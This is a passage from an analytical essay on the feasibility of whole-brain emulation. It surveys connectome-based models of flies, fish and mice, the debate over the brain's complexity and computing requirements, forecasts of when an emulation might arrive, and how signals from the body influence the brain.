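Critics objected that the connectome contributes very little to the simulated fly's behavior. In a real fly, at least 15,000 neurons in the ventral nerve cord, the equivalent of a spinal cord, turn commands into coordinated steps. Eon's model has none of these neurons. The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that a short script could replace the brain by making the fly clean if there is dust, eat if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward, and the video would look much the same.

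Srinivas Turaga, a co-author of the visual model that Eon used, similarly said in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. Kenneth Hayworth, who advises Eon and runs the Brain Preservation Foundation, said he had urged the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*. Andregg replied to critics that uploading comes in degrees. Shiu accepted that the result is not a full copy of a fly and said he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

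Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) showed in *The digital sphinx* that realistic walking by a virtual fly is little evidence that its brain model is accurate. They connected a worm's connectome to a virtual fly's body. Signals from 148 sensors in the body went to the worm's 82 sensory neurons through random connections. A separate neural network learned, by imitating recordings of real flies, to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's six legs. The hybrid walked very realistically, even though worms have no legs.

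All the learning took place in the separate network, and the worm's synapses never changed. Brunton and colleagues conclude that a randomly connected network could have worked equally well in place of the worm's, although they do not report trying one. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory told The Transmitter that this comparison would be an important control for anyone combining a connectome with deep learning. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes another virtual fly, which uses no connectome and walks and flies under the control of a network trained on the movements of real flies.

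Realistic movement is therefore almost no evidence that a brain model is accurate. This doesn't count against Shiu's original results, because his team had tested them against particular neurons in living flies. Adding a body made the model more impressive to watch but provided no further test of its accuracy.

Behaviour can be a harder test of a model if researchers also disable parts of the brain. In 2024, Cowley and colleagues silenced 23 types of visual neuron, one type at a time, in male flies during courtship. They trained a network with 23 matching units to predict the males' movements and songs, switching off the matching unit for data from flies with a silenced type. They then compared the units with recordings of real neurons, which they had not used in training, and found a correlation of 35%, so even this method recovered only part of what the neurons were doing.

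People also disagree about how far away a real fly emulation is. The essay criticising Eon reports that much of the fly research community thought an upload was probably decades away, while the Allen Institute estimates three to eight years. Different definitions may explain part of the gap, since under the essay's definition an uploaded fly must be able to do everything the original could.

### Predicting activity in fish and mice

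A larval zebrafish has about 100,000 neurons and a transparent brain, so researchers can record most of its neurons at once. In 2024, Vishwanathan and colleagues mapped about 3,000 neurons in the brainstem of one fish, including the circuit that holds the eyes in position. They used this wiring to build a very simple model. Each neuron had only a firing rate, which was a weighted sum of its inputs, with weights based on the number of synapses. The model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position, as measured in 20 other fish.

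ZAPBench, a benchmark that Lueckmann and colleagues published in 2025, covers nearly the whole brain of one fish but does not yet use data on how the neurons are connected. It contains two hours of recordings from about 70,000 neurons, made while the fish saw moving patterns, flashes and other scenes in nine experiments. A model has to predict upcoming activity from a stretch of past activity, and its score is the average difference between the predicted and measured activity. One of the nine experiments is left out of the training data to test whether the model can predict activity in a new situation.

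One of the strongest early entries, by Immer and colleagues, works on the three-dimensional video of the brain instead of separating it into neurons. It beat models that use each neuron's activity when the models were given only a short stretch of past activity, but roughly tied with them when they were given more. In the experiment left out of training, it generalised better when predicting one step ahead than when predicting further. Training it on two other fish first did not help. In September 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues still considered accurate forecasting an unsolved problem.

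ZAPBench will provide more evidence about the detail needed once researchers finish mapping the wiring of the same fish's brain. They will then be able to add this connectome to a model and measure how much the forecasts improve. The benchmark can't show whether the exact timing of spikes matters, because it has only about one image per second, roughly a hundred times too slow for the fastest neurons.

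The best predictions in mice also come from a model that isn't built from a map of the brain's wiring. In 2025, Wang and colleagues trained a neural network on 900 minutes of recordings from about 67,000 neurons in the visual cortex, made while mice watched films. One part of the network estimates what reaches the eye, another tracks the animal's behaviour, and a shared core processes both. A final part translates the core's activity into predictions for each neuron. The team trained the core on data from eight mice and then fitted only the other parts to each new mouse, which was more accurate than training a separate network for every animal. The model predicted responses to new films, and its simulated neurons responded most strongly to the same orientations and positions as the real ones.

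This model is a simulation, not an emulation. Each of its neurons is only an output of the core, so deleting one changes nothing else, whereas a neuron in a mouse affects other neurons. The model therefore can't predict what would happen if an experimenter silenced a neuron. The core also can't be a copy of any mouse's circuit, because the same core is used for several mice with different wiring.

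The MICrONS data could support a better model because they combine activity and wiring from the same tissue. But most of the axon reconstructions still need correcting, and many inputs come from outside the mapped volume.

### Models built from cellular detail

The Blue Brain Project in Switzerland tried to reproduce brain tissue in great detail before anyone had a large map of its wiring. Its most recent major model, published in 2024, covers 36 cubic millimetres of a young rat's cortex, with 4.2 million compartment-model neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. The team placed 60 types of neuron according to measured densities, connected cells whose branches came close together, and then removed connections until their numbers matched those in real tissue. The model produced realistic spontaneous activity and responses to simulated whisker movements. It also reproduced the results of experiments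 that switched off selected neurons in animals.

The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that the wiring was realistic only in a statistical sense. Some of the data also came from mice, older rats or other areas of cortex. Very different settings might have matched the recordings just as well, as with the crab's stomach circuit.

Henry Markram, who founded Blue Brain, said in 2009 that a simulated human brain was possible within ten years. The Human Brain Project, a large European programme that he helped to launch in 2013, ended in 2023 without building one. It did produce brain atlases, software and shared computing facilities.

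A model of mouse visual cortex from the Allen Institute shows that a simulation can match the brain's firing but not its electric currents, so how accurate it appears depends on the choice of test. Billeh and colleagues published the model in 2020, with about 52,000 detailed neurons surrounded by 179,000 point neurons. They adjusted the connections until the firing matched recordings from mice, and other experiments confirmed some of the model's predictions about the circuit's wiring. In 2023, Rimehaug and colleagues tested the model against the pattern of electric current flowing into and out of cells at different depths of the cortex. The model got this pattern wrong until they changed the strengths of its connections and added feedback from other areas.

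### Is a simple model enough?

The fly and fish results suggest that very simple model neurons can be enough to predict which cells take part in a quick response to a stimulus, provided modellers have an accurate wiring diagram and know which neurons excite and which inhibit. Slower processes, such as a neuropeptide building up over several minutes or a synapse changing with experience, would make little difference to a simulated second of feeding. A simple model's success in such a test is therefore good evidence about fast signals but almost none about learning, hunger or sleep.

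The worm may also be a misleading guide to larger brains. In the comments on the essay about Eon's fly, one reader argued that the worm has so few neurons that each has a specialised job, so a model has to get every one right. In a brain with 100,000 or more, neurons may be more interchangeable and errors may average out. Another reader replied that errors average out only if they are independent. A tiny dose of LSD changes the whole brain's behaviour because it affects many neurons in the same way, and leaving out a signalling chemical would produce the same kind of error.

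This is a strong reply, and it applies to the fly as well as the worm. A model could make accurate predictions for a calm, hungry fly but fail once the fly had eaten or mated, and none of the tests described here rules that out.

To find out how much detail is enough, researchers would need to vary the detail in a model while keeping the animal, data and tests the same. The plan to record small animals' brain activity and then map the same brains would supply much of the data for a decisive experiment. Researchers would also have to record the animals in different states: hungry, asleep and after training. They could then build a series of models, starting with point neurons and synapses and adding gap junctions, neuropeptides and compartments one at a time. For comparison, they would include a model with the same number of connections placed at random. They would have to test the models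 on neurons, animals and states that were not used to fit them. Zanichelli and colleagues want tests of emulations to include bodily behaviour and responses to controlled interference, in addition to predictions of activity. Carboncopies, a non-profit that promotes brain emulation, responded to Eon's announcement by calling for agreed criteria of success.

Repeating the same stimulation in the same animal would show how much the brain's response varies by itself, and no model could be expected to predict the response more accurately than this variation allows. If the simplest model came close to this limit in every state, the extra detail would be unnecessary for that species. If the errors fell sharply only after the modellers added neuropeptides, an emulation would need them. If the errors stayed large at every level of detail, either the measurements would be too poor or the models would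 lack something nobody has identified.

The worm is the most practical animal to start with. In 2023, Haspel and colleagues proposed systematically stimulating its neurons to work out how each one responds to its inputs, which they expected to take thousands of hours of experiments. The fly has almost 20 billion possible pairs of neurons, far too many to test. Pospisil and colleagues suggest testing only the pairs that share a synapse, about one in 10,000, leaving roughly 2 million. But this assumes that neurons without a shared synapse don't directly affect each other, and experiments on the worm have already found some that do.

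## Does ignorance of the brain's complexity defeat the case for feasibility?

Estimates of the computing power an emulation needs include only the mechanisms that somebody has thought to count. Nobody can estimate how much computation an undiscovered mechanism would add, or how hard it would be to measure. Critics of brain emulation therefore think its supporters have mistaken a partial total for the full one. The full requirements might be only slightly higher, but the critics see no reason to call a project feasible when its requirements are unknown.

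### The complexity brake

*The Singularity Isn't Near* (Allen and Greaves, 2011) named this difficulty the "complexity brake". Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves were arguing against Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist who expected machines to surpass human intelligence by about 2045. They argued that software capable of this requires a deep scientific understanding of cognition, which gets harder to extend as it grows. Each advance reveals more specialised structures, and scientists have to make their theories more complicated to cover them. Allen and Greaves added that major discoveries come irregularly, so nobody can predict their dates from the steady improvement of computers.

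One argument is that even a detailed brain scan would not make up for ignorance of how the brain works. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* describes a comparison with a bird, whose flight can't be simulated from a complete diagram of its anatomy without also knowing how the parts work together. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* objects that the argument includes no measure of how much understanding is needed or how fast neuroscience is gaining it. Without one, the argument doesn't rule out reaching that understanding by 2045, even if it is far off and progress is slow.

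Scientific American's *Modular complexity, and reverse engineering the brain* describes the neuroscientist Christof Koch's attempt to quantify the complexity brake. He considered all the ways in which the parts of a system might interact in groups, which multiply rapidly as parts are added. For the 2 million neurons of a visual cortex, checking every possible grouping would take about 10 million years, even if the technology improved as fast as computer chips have. But an emulation only has to reproduce the connections that exist. At a few thousand synapses per neuron, 2 million neurons have roughly 10 billion connections, and the larger patterns should follow if the model gets each one right.

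Kenneth Miller, a theoretical neuroscientist at Columbia University, made a more specific case in a 2015 *New York Times* article, quoted at length in Freethought Blogs' *We’ll get brain-uploading about the time we get teleportation* (2015). His "wild guess" was that producing a human connectome would take centuries. He argued that even then, modellers would know only the average strength of each connection, whereas real strengths change over milliseconds to years, and differently at each synapse. Miller compared this to describing air traffic by the average number of flights between each pair of airports.

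Miller also asked why a synapse needs more than 1,000 kinds of protein. It may need them to continually adjust how easily it can change, based on its past activity. According to current theory, a brain without this ability would either lose its memories quickly or have great trouble forming new ones. Electronic Design's *Neuroscientist considers problem of uploading the human brain* reports that Miller concluded the technology to recreate a person's mind might be "thousands or even millions of years" away.

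Miller's timescale of "centuries" now looks too pessimistic, but his point about changing synapses has held up much better. When he wrote, the best reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue contained 1,700 synapses. About a decade later, the MICrONS map of mouse cortex contains 523 million, a 300,000-fold increase. Another increase of that size would reach the low estimate for a human brain. However, software traced most of the MICrONS axons without human correction, and the next decade may not bring as much progress. A structural map also still doesn't show how synapses change.

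### Kurzweil's reply and the size of the genome

Kurzweil answered Allen in the same magazine, and *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reprints much of the exchange. Kurzweil compared technological progress to a gas, in which each particle moves unpredictably but the whole follows precise laws. Individual projects may fail, but the price of computing has fallen along a smooth curve. The psychologist Gary Marcus replied similarly to Miller in 2015, saying that the ratio between the brain's complexity and the pace of progress is what matters. He expected brain uploads "within a century or two at most".

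Extrapolating from past progress is a good reply to this objection where progress can be measured. Engineers can plot operations per dollar or the cost of mapping a neuron, and both have improved enormously. We have no comparable measure of knowledge about how synapses change, so there is no trend to extrapolate.

Kurzweil also argued that the brain can't be as complicated as Allen thought, because its design has to fit in the genome. Gizmodo's *Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain* gives the arithmetic. The genome has 3 billion base pairs at two bits each, or about 800 million bytes. Removing repetition leaves about 50 million bytes. Kurzweil assigns half of these to the brain, or 25 million bytes, which is about a million lines of code.

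A finished brain holds far more information than Kurzweil's 25 million bytes. Recording only which neuron each of 10¹⁴ synapses connects to, at 37 bits per synapse, takes about 460 terabytes, or 18 million times as much. In Edge's *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT*, Kurzweil himself puts the brain's connection data at a million times the information in the genome, and explains that the genome specifies processes that start with randomness and then organise themselves.

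But this explanation weakens the argument. If the genome is a recipe, getting a brain from it requires simulating how proteins fold and how an embryo grows. The recipe is short only because it leaves out the chemistry and physics that turn it into a brain. A short description can also be very hard to find and take enormous computing power to run, so we can infer almost nothing about the difficulty of emulation from the 25 million bytes. We can infer even less about an individual's brain, because nobody's memories are in their genome. Kurzweil himself says experience adds a significant amount of information.

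The brain's cells all develop from nearly the same DNA, so 86 billion neurons can't follow 86 billion unrelated sets of rules. Researchers can therefore study types of neuron and synapse instead of learning the rules of each one separately. The complexity brake should eventually stop slowing progress, but this could take a long time because the products of thousands of genes can interact in so many ways.

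Kurzweil also told Allen that he doesn't propose simulating a whole brain from the bottom up without understanding how it processes information, and that "we do need to understand in detail how individual types of neurons work". The two men agreed that emulation requires this understanding but disagreed about how soon science would achieve it.

### Copying without understanding

Other defenders of emulation deny that people must understand the brain before they can emulate it. In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, Cannon (2011) replied to Allen that scanning lets people simulate systems they do not understand. Sandberg and Bostrom argue more carefully that builders need to know how the brain's parts respond to signals, but not why the brain has those parts.

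A team did this kind of copying on the MOS 6502, a 1970s microprocessor that ran the Apple I and early Atari games. Marginal Revolution's *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?* (2016) quotes the team, which took detailed photographs of the chip, outlined about 20,000 physical components, and worked out the circuits from how the components touched. Their simulation of every transistor was accurate enough to play the original games.

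*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) used this simulation to test the methods of neuroscience on a system that engineers already understand completely. The chip's "behaviours" were three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording could record everything and interfere with anything, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. They removed transistors one at a time, mimicking studies of brain damage, and analysed the transistors' switching as if it were the spiking of neurons.

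The methods mostly failed to reveal how the chip works. For example, removing certain transistors stopped one game but not the others, so a researcher might conclude that the chip has "Donkey Kong transistors", although each transistor does a small, general job that only one game needed. Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, calls the study controversial, and brains may suit these methods better than a chip does. But the study is a serious reason to doubt that enough data will explain the brain by itself.

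The experiment supports both sides of the argument about emulation. The copy would have worked just as well if its builders had never learned how the chip organises its calculations, so the failure to explain the chip does not count against copying it. However, the builders knew what a transistor does, and without that knowledge, photographs of the chip would have been useless. The chip is made almost entirely of these switches, which all follow one simple rule, and its designers made sure the rule would hold despite small physical differences between the switches.

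Such a person could probably have discovered a transistor's rule by taking one out and measuring its output for each input. Neuroscientists do much the same with cells in slices of tissue. A brain requires much more work because it has many kinds of parts (Blue Brain used 60 types of neuron for one region of rat cortex) and because a neuron's rule changes with its history and chemical surroundings.

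Errors in an emulated brain would also be hard to trace. The people who copied the chip could check their copy against software known to run on the original. If an emulated brain had seizures, its builders would have to find the faulty rule among thousands, relying on the kinds of analysis that failed on the microprocessor. They don't need a theory of thought, but they do need reliable rules for neurons and synapses, or some way to trace a fault.

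### Falling back on a finer model

If a model fails because it leaves something out, its builders could move to a finer level of detail that includes the missing process, even if they never identify it. This is the usual answer to worries about unknown mechanisms, and the 2008 estimates show roughly how much computing power this would require.

Each 1,000-fold increase in computing power requires about ten doublings, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The speed of leading supercomputers doubled about every 16 months between the Earth Simulator in 2004 and El Capitan in 2024. The table is based on the generous assumption that this rate continues.

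| Moving from | to | Increase in FLOP/s | Doublings | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking network | Electrophysiology | 10,000 | 13 | 17 |
| Electrophysiology | Metabolome | 1,000 | 10 | 13 |
| Metabolome | Proteome | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| Proteome | States of protein complexes | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| States of complexes | Their distribution | 1,000 | 10 | 13 |
| Distribution | Single molecules | 10¹³ | 43 | 56 |

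Going one or two steps down would delay an emulation by decades but would not rule it out. Going all the way down would take 83 doublings, or about 108 years, and physical limits would probably end the trend long before then.

Measurement may become a limit before computing power does. A metabolome model tracks 10¹⁸ separate concentrations, while current methods can label about 20 proteins in one piece of tissue. The biologist PZ Myers, writing for Freethought Blogs, points out that preparing a cell for the microscope preserves its structure but destroys its ion concentrations.

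Modellers might not need all these values. Living cells constantly regulate their own chemistry, so a model with the right rules might settle into a realistic state from approximate starting values. But at this level, the rules include the speed of each chemical reaction and how every other substance affects it. Scientists have measured only a fraction of these, so a finer model has many more unknown rules than a coarser one.

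Uncertainty about the rules stops being a problem only at the level of atoms, whose laws physicists know very well. But simulating a brain at that level needs 10⁴³ FLOP/s, and nobody could measure the atoms' starting positions. The rules are uncertain at the levels that people could feasibly measure and simulate.

A version of the fallback that needs less computation is more promising. Researchers could simulate a single synapse in molecular detail, work out a simple rule that reproduces its behaviour, and use only that rule in the whole brain. They would then simulate the fine detail once per type of synapse instead of 10¹⁴ times. Compressing the simulated pyramidal cell into a network with about 8,000 parameters was a step of this kind. The method still assumes scale separation, because a simple rule has to exist, and the detailed simulation has to include the process that matters.

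### What the brain's tolerance of noise shows

The chemistry of a living brain changes from moment to moment. Synapses often fail to release their neurotransmitter when a spike arrives, and molecules move at random. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Why Brain Emulation is Coming Sooner Than Many Think*, a reply to Miller, argues that such a noisy system is unlikely to depend on the details of individual molecules. The brain also has considerable redundancy, and people remain themselves after a mild stroke, a fever or a few drinks.

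Opponents of emulation sometimes unintentionally give evidence for this argument. In IEEE Spectrum's *The consciousness conundrum*, the Nobel laureate Gerald Edelman says that giving a brain exactly the same input twice never produces the same signals, which he offers as proof of the brain's complexity. But if people recognise a face each time despite different signals, recognition can't depend on the exact signals. Some of the variation may reflect attention, mood or recent learning rather than noise, though, and an emulation would have to reproduce those.

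The noise argument is a strong objection to the demand for perfect copying. Surgeons sometimes cool patients until their brains show no electrical activity, and many of these patients wake with their memories. Long-term memories therefore don't depend on uninterrupted electrical activity, and a scan doesn't need to catch every ion in motion. So Myers is too strict in thinking that one would have to freeze a brain instantly, record every molecule and restart the copy in the same state.

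As in the dispute over the worm, the argument also depends on whether a model's errors are independent, and simple arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose a neuron has 10,000 inputs of similar strength, and the model gets each one wrong by about 30%, independently of the others. The error in their sum is only

30% ÷ √10,000 = 0.3%.

If the model leaves out a chemical that strengthens all 10,000 synapses by 10%, the sum of their inputs is wrong by about 9%, however many inputs there are. Random variation in a healthy brain shows that it can cope with random errors, but is little evidence about errors that affect every synapse in the same way. Drugs provide better evidence about these shared errors, and it is mixed. A person functions normally after a cup of coffee but loses consciousness under a modest dose of anaesthetic.

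Evidence from injuries has a similar limitation. A stroke kills some cells, but the remaining cells still follow the right rules, whereas a mistaken rule in an emulation would affect every cell of that type. Injuries can also destroy one ability and spare another. After surgeons removed most of Henry Molaison's hippocampus on both sides, he kept many old memories but could form almost no new ones. An emulation with a wrong rule for learning might also seem normal in a short conversation.

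The brain also works to keep itself stable. Miller notes that synapses and dendrites constantly adapt, partly to prevent seizures. A model that leaves out the processes behind this adaptation also loses some of the brain's tolerance of error. A commenter on Myers's essay suggested that an emulation need only resemble the original as closely as a person in the morning resembles the same person the night before. Myers replied that scanning errors are unlike overnight changes, because a brain works both before and after the night, while a damaged copy may not work. He is right that the kind of difference matters as much as its size.

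The acceptable amount of error also depends on the emulation's purpose. The Brain Preservation Foundation asks whether people would be satisfied with an emulation that had their memories but used "species average" values for how they learn. The foundation may be too optimistic, though. In 2015 it expected validated models of long-term memory storage, at least in simple animals, within a decade, but neuroscientists surveyed in 2025 still disagreed about which physical features hold a memory.

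### Could the requirements be lower, and who has to prove it?

Ignorance can also make an estimate too high, because people who don't know which details matter will include many unnecessary ones in their models. The estimate of nearly 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for networks that imitate dendrites fell about two-thousandfold when researchers designed a better network for the same neuron. Carlsmith found arguments for numbers both above and below his main range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and considered the arguments for lower numbers stronger.

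This helps emulation less than it helps task performance, because an emulation can leave out a process only if a simpler one plays the same causal role. Carlsmith also warns that the experts he spoke to may have been unusually sympathetic to low estimates.

Carlsmith found that these experts differed over the burden of proof. Some assume that a biological detail matters until someone builds a working model without it, while others leave it out until someone shows that it matters. Two neuroscientists can therefore agree on every experimental result and still give estimates that differ by many powers of ten.

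Signals outside synapses in the worm and astrocytes in the zebrafish turned out to affect behaviour, which is evidence for caution about leaving out biological detail. But the fruit fly model that left out nearly everything except wiring and spikes predicted feeding and grooming well, which suggests that much of this detail can sometimes be omitted. These results don't settle how much detail is needed to emulate a human brain that learns over years.

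Whoever makes the stronger claim should bear the burden of proof. Someone asking for $10 billion to build an emulation should show that their chosen level of detail works in an animal, and someone who says emulation will never happen should identify a process that no practical model can capture. Nobody has shown that emulation works or that it can't, and we can't infer a probability from either fact.

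Carlsmith notes that it is also easier to show that something is enough than that it is necessary. One faithful emulation of a mouse would prove that its level of detail was enough for a mouse. Even a hundred failed attempts would not prove that more detail was needed, because poor measurements or mistakes by the builders could also explain the failures.

### What the uncertainty does to forecasts

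Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, turned these uncertainties into a distribution of dates. A Monte Carlo model draws its unknown quantities at random many times and counts the results. Each of Sandberg's 100,000 runs went through the following steps:

1. Choose the level of detail at random, centred on detailed electrophysiology with a spread of about one level, and look up the computing power it needs.
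2. Choose a hardware budget between $1 million and $1 billion.
3. Choose a future path for the price of computing, fitted to past data but levelling off eventually, and find when the budget buys enough.
4. Choose a start date for serious scanning research within the next 30 years, and then the time needed for scanning and for the neuroscience that turns a scan into a working model.
5. Take the latest of the three dates, for hardware, scanning and neuroscience, as the date of the first emulation.

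Among the runs that succeeded, the median date was 2064, and half fell between 2053 and 2080. The chance of success before 2040 was 2.4%. Hardware arrived last in 56% of runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

In another 20% of all runs, computers never became powerful enough. The median of 2064 excludes these runs. If they count as failures, the chance of an emulation reaches 50% only in the early 2070s. When Sandberg used a different set of data on past computer prices, the median for successful runs barely moved, to 2059, but 51% of runs now failed, so the chance of an emulation never reached 50%. Neuroscience also replaced hardware as the most common bottleneck.

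The model's hardware figures are very uncertain. For 2100, the 90% range for computing power per dollar spans 37 powers of ten. At the top of that range, a dollar buys 3 × 10⁵² operations per second, which would require about 300 kilograms of computer running at the ultimate physical limit Sandberg quotes. He also concludes that emulation is probably infeasible if it needs more than 10²⁷ MIPS (millions of instructions per second), which he describes as roughly the proteome level. In the 2008 table, however, emulation at the proteome level needs ten million times less computing power. If he meant 10²⁷ operations per second, the two figures agree to within a factor of ten.

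A more basic limitation is that the model assumes scientists can eventually turn a scan into a working emulation. Sandberg says the probability of this can't be estimated. He also doubts that anyone can forecast how long it will take, because people will learn what kind of problem it is, and which past projects it resembles, too late for the comparison to help. This is very close to the critics' original complaint, so the model can't be used to answer it. Sandberg describes the model's results as largely a combination of his own guesses.

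Experts still disagree about when emulation will arrive. The neuroscientists surveyed in 2025 gave a median date about sixty years later than Sandberg's, while the Allen Institute, which Paul Allen co-founded, expected a human emulation within a few decades. The institute also wrote in 2026 that scientists now consider it "a matter of when, not if". The survey does not support this claim about the field, since its median respondent gave less than even odds that a preserved brain could yield an emulation, even in theory.

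The 2025 and 2026 forecasts come from different groups of people, who may also have been predicting different things, so the difference between them doesn't show that neuroscientists changed their minds. A model with the right wiring and simple neurons could arrive decades before one that remembers a particular person's life and goes on learning. The institute itself expects that even with vastly more computing power, scientists could still have to infer what some neurons do.

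### Possible, buildable or soon?

Ignorance of the brain's complexity is a very weak objection to emulation in principle, because there is no good evidence that any process in the brain is non-computable. Miller, one of the sharpest critics, says he sees no reason in principle why emulation could not happen in the very far future. Allen and Greaves also accepted that machines might one day surpass human intelligence.

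Whether people could build an emulation with foreseeable resources is an open question, and here the objection does undermine confident answers on either side. If behaviour depends on nothing finer than electrophysiology, the hardware needed is about 13 doublings beyond El Capitan, and the main task is to learn the rules for each type of cell and synapse, an enormous but familiar kind of scientific work. If an emulation has to track the concentrations of thousands of molecules throughout the brain, the measurements will probably be infeasible even if the computing is not. Any single estimate of the resources needed for a human emulation therefore depends on a guess about the level of detail required. Emulating a generic human brain is more likely to be feasible than emulating a particular person's.

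The critics' strongest argument is that an emulation is unlikely to come soon. For a human brain to be emulated within about twenty years, a simple model would have to be detailed enough, scanning would have to become vastly cheaper, and scientists would have to learn how human synapses change with experience, all at about the same time. Researchers do not expect to have even a complete map of a mouse's brain for another 10 to 15 years.

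## How does the rest of the body affect the brain?

The body affects the brain through nerves and through the blood. Nerve fibres carry signals to particular places in the brain within milliseconds to seconds. Hormones, nutrients and immune molecules travel in the bloodstream and usually take longer, but they can reach many regions at once, much as neuromodulators made inside the brain do. The brain also changes the state of the body, which in turn affects the brain.

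Most of the causal evidence comes from mice and rats, because experimenters can switch chosen cells on and off in these animals. Evidence in people comes mainly from correlations, drug trials, injuries and surgery.

### The senses, the muscles and the spinal cord

Twelve pairs of nerves connect directly to the brain, and 31 pairs connect to the spinal cord. Each optic nerve has roughly a million fibres, and about a million run from each side of the cortex into the spinal cord to control movement. Thick fibres insulated with myelin carry signals fastest. *Strategies for precision vagus neuromodulation* gives a speed of 70 to 120 metres a second for the fibres that control the voice box. At 70 metres a second, a signal would travel the metre and a half from foot to brain in about a fiftieth of a second. Thin fibres without myelin, which carry dull pain, warmth and the feel of gentle stroking,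 conduct signals at about one metre a second.

Signals from the muscles may influence mood. In 2012, Axel Wollmer and colleagues injected either botulinum toxin, which paralyses the frown muscles, or salt water between the eyebrows of 30 people with persistent depression. Six weeks later, depression scores had fallen by an average of 47% in the toxin group and 9% in the salt water group. The team suggested that feedback from frowning helps to keep people depressed. But patients can see in a mirror whether their foreheads still move, so many could have guessed which injection they had received.

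### The vagus nerve, the heart and the lungs

The vagus nerves, one on each side of the neck, link the brainstem to the heart, lungs and most of the digestive tract. According to *Without getting under your skin*, roughly 80% of their fibres carry signals towards the brain.

Counts of these fibres vary widely. *Strategies for precision vagus neuromodulation* gives 50,000 to 60,000 in humans, while *Without getting under your skin* gives up to 200,000 for the right nerve and about 100,000 for the left. In *Human organ donor-derived vagus nerve biopsies allow for well-preserved ultrastructure*, Havton, Biscola and colleagues (2021) used an electron microscope, which is necessary because most of the fibres are very thin. Seven samples from the neck averaged 112,000 fibres but ranged from 42,000 to 173,000. The four right nerves averaged about 148,000 and the three left ones about 63,000. They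 counted the fibres in a small area of each nerve and scaled up, so sampling error may explain some of the spread. If these averages are typical, about 170,000 vagal fibres carry signals to a person's brain, a sixth as many as in one optic nerve. Most of them lack myelin, so a signal from the abdomen takes around half a second to arrive.

Pressure sensors in the large arteries send a signal to the brainstem with every heartbeat. Electrodes on the scalp commonly pick up the cortex's response 200 to 600 milliseconds after the heart's main electrical pulse, according to *I sync, therefore I am*.

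A racing heart can make a mouse more cautious. Hsueh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Cardiogenic control of affective behavioural state*, used a virus to give mouse heart muscle a light-sensitive protein, then put the mice in vests with a small lamp that paced the heart through the skin. They paced the heart at 900 beats a minute in half-second bursts. In a maze with exposed and walled arms, the 16 paced mice spent less time in the exposed arms than 16 controls. Pacing at 660 beats a minute, within the normal range, made no difference.

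Pacing the heart changed the mice's behaviour only when the brain also detected danger in the surroundings. Mice did not avoid the side of a box where the pacing switched on, and thirsty mice pressed a lever for water as often as usual. When one press in ten gave a mild shock, the paced mice pressed less, and three of the eight stopped before the end of the session. Unpaced mice pressed less only when the shocks came three times as often. Silencing the insula, a part of the cortex that receives information about the body's internal state, reduced the anxious behaviour.

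*The Mind From Within* (Monti and Aglioti, 2026) reviews similar effects in people. In one experiment, participants who were poor at sensing their heartbeats remembered fewer of the words shown during a heart contraction than of those shown between contractions. In a shooting simulation, white participants were more likely to fire at unarmed Black targets during a contraction. The experimenters controlled the timing, so these results are more than correlations. But both effects are changes in performance within a single heartbeat, and the review cites contrary findings for several related effects.

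Breathing has similar effects. People who press a button whenever they feel like it tend to do so while breathing out, but this pattern disappears when they press in response to a signal.

The lungs also affect thought by changing the blood. Joseph Allen and colleagues tested office workers in a laboratory office on days with different air quality. Their scores on decision-making tests were 61% higher with low levels of chemical vapours than in air typical of a conventional building, and 101% higher when the ventilation was also better. Raising carbon dioxide alone cut performance by up to 50%. These effects are very large for ordinary indoor air, but they do not require any detailed message from the lungs. An organ can affect thinking by sending the brain a specific signal or simply by keeping the brain in good or bad working condition, and Monti and Aglioti's review includes many examples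 of both.

### The gut and its microbes

The gut has its own nervous system, a network of neurons in its walls that controls movement and secretion. Among reviews published in 2025, *How the gut microbiome shapes learning and memory* gives a total of nearly 100 million neurons, while *Digestive Neurobiology in Autism* gives 400 to 600 million. The best-documented figure is 168 million, from *How big is the little brain in the gut?*, which describes itself as the first comprehensive count. Its researchers stained neurons in samples from the whole length of the digestive tract, then multiplied their density by published measurements of the human gut. The total is close to the number of neurons in the spinal cord and about 0.2% of the number in the brain.

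The known function of the gut's nervous system is digestion, although people often call it a "second brain". According to *Perineural invasion in colorectal cancer*, it can keep the gut working without any connection to the vagus nerve. Its signals reach the brain through the vagus nerve, the spinal nerves, hormones and immune molecules.

*Gut-to-brain interoceptive pathways in emotion-related behaviors* (Otsuki, Ichiki and Terunuma, 2026) reviews rodent experiments. When researchers used light to activate neurons in the colon wall, healthy mice hunched their backs as if in pain but did not learn to avoid the place where it happened. Mice with inflamed colons showed signs of avoidance. In another experiment, mice worked to switch on a light that activated right-sided vagal neurons from the upper gut, and dopamine signalling in their brains increased. Activating the left-sided neurons had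 neither effect.

Studies of the vagus nerve and anxiety in rats have produced conflicting results. Rats became bolder after surgeons cut the nerve below the diaphragm, but more anxious after a cut in the neck. Activating the neurons that serve the stomach made rats more anxious, while electrical stimulation of the whole nerve calmed them. Otsuki and colleagues suggest that the results conflict partly because a cut in the neck also severs fibres from other organs and fibres that carry commands from the brain. They also warn that a rat may avoid open spaces because of pain, nausea or a change in metabolism rather than anxiety. They consider the direct evidence that the gut affects emotional behaviour still limited.

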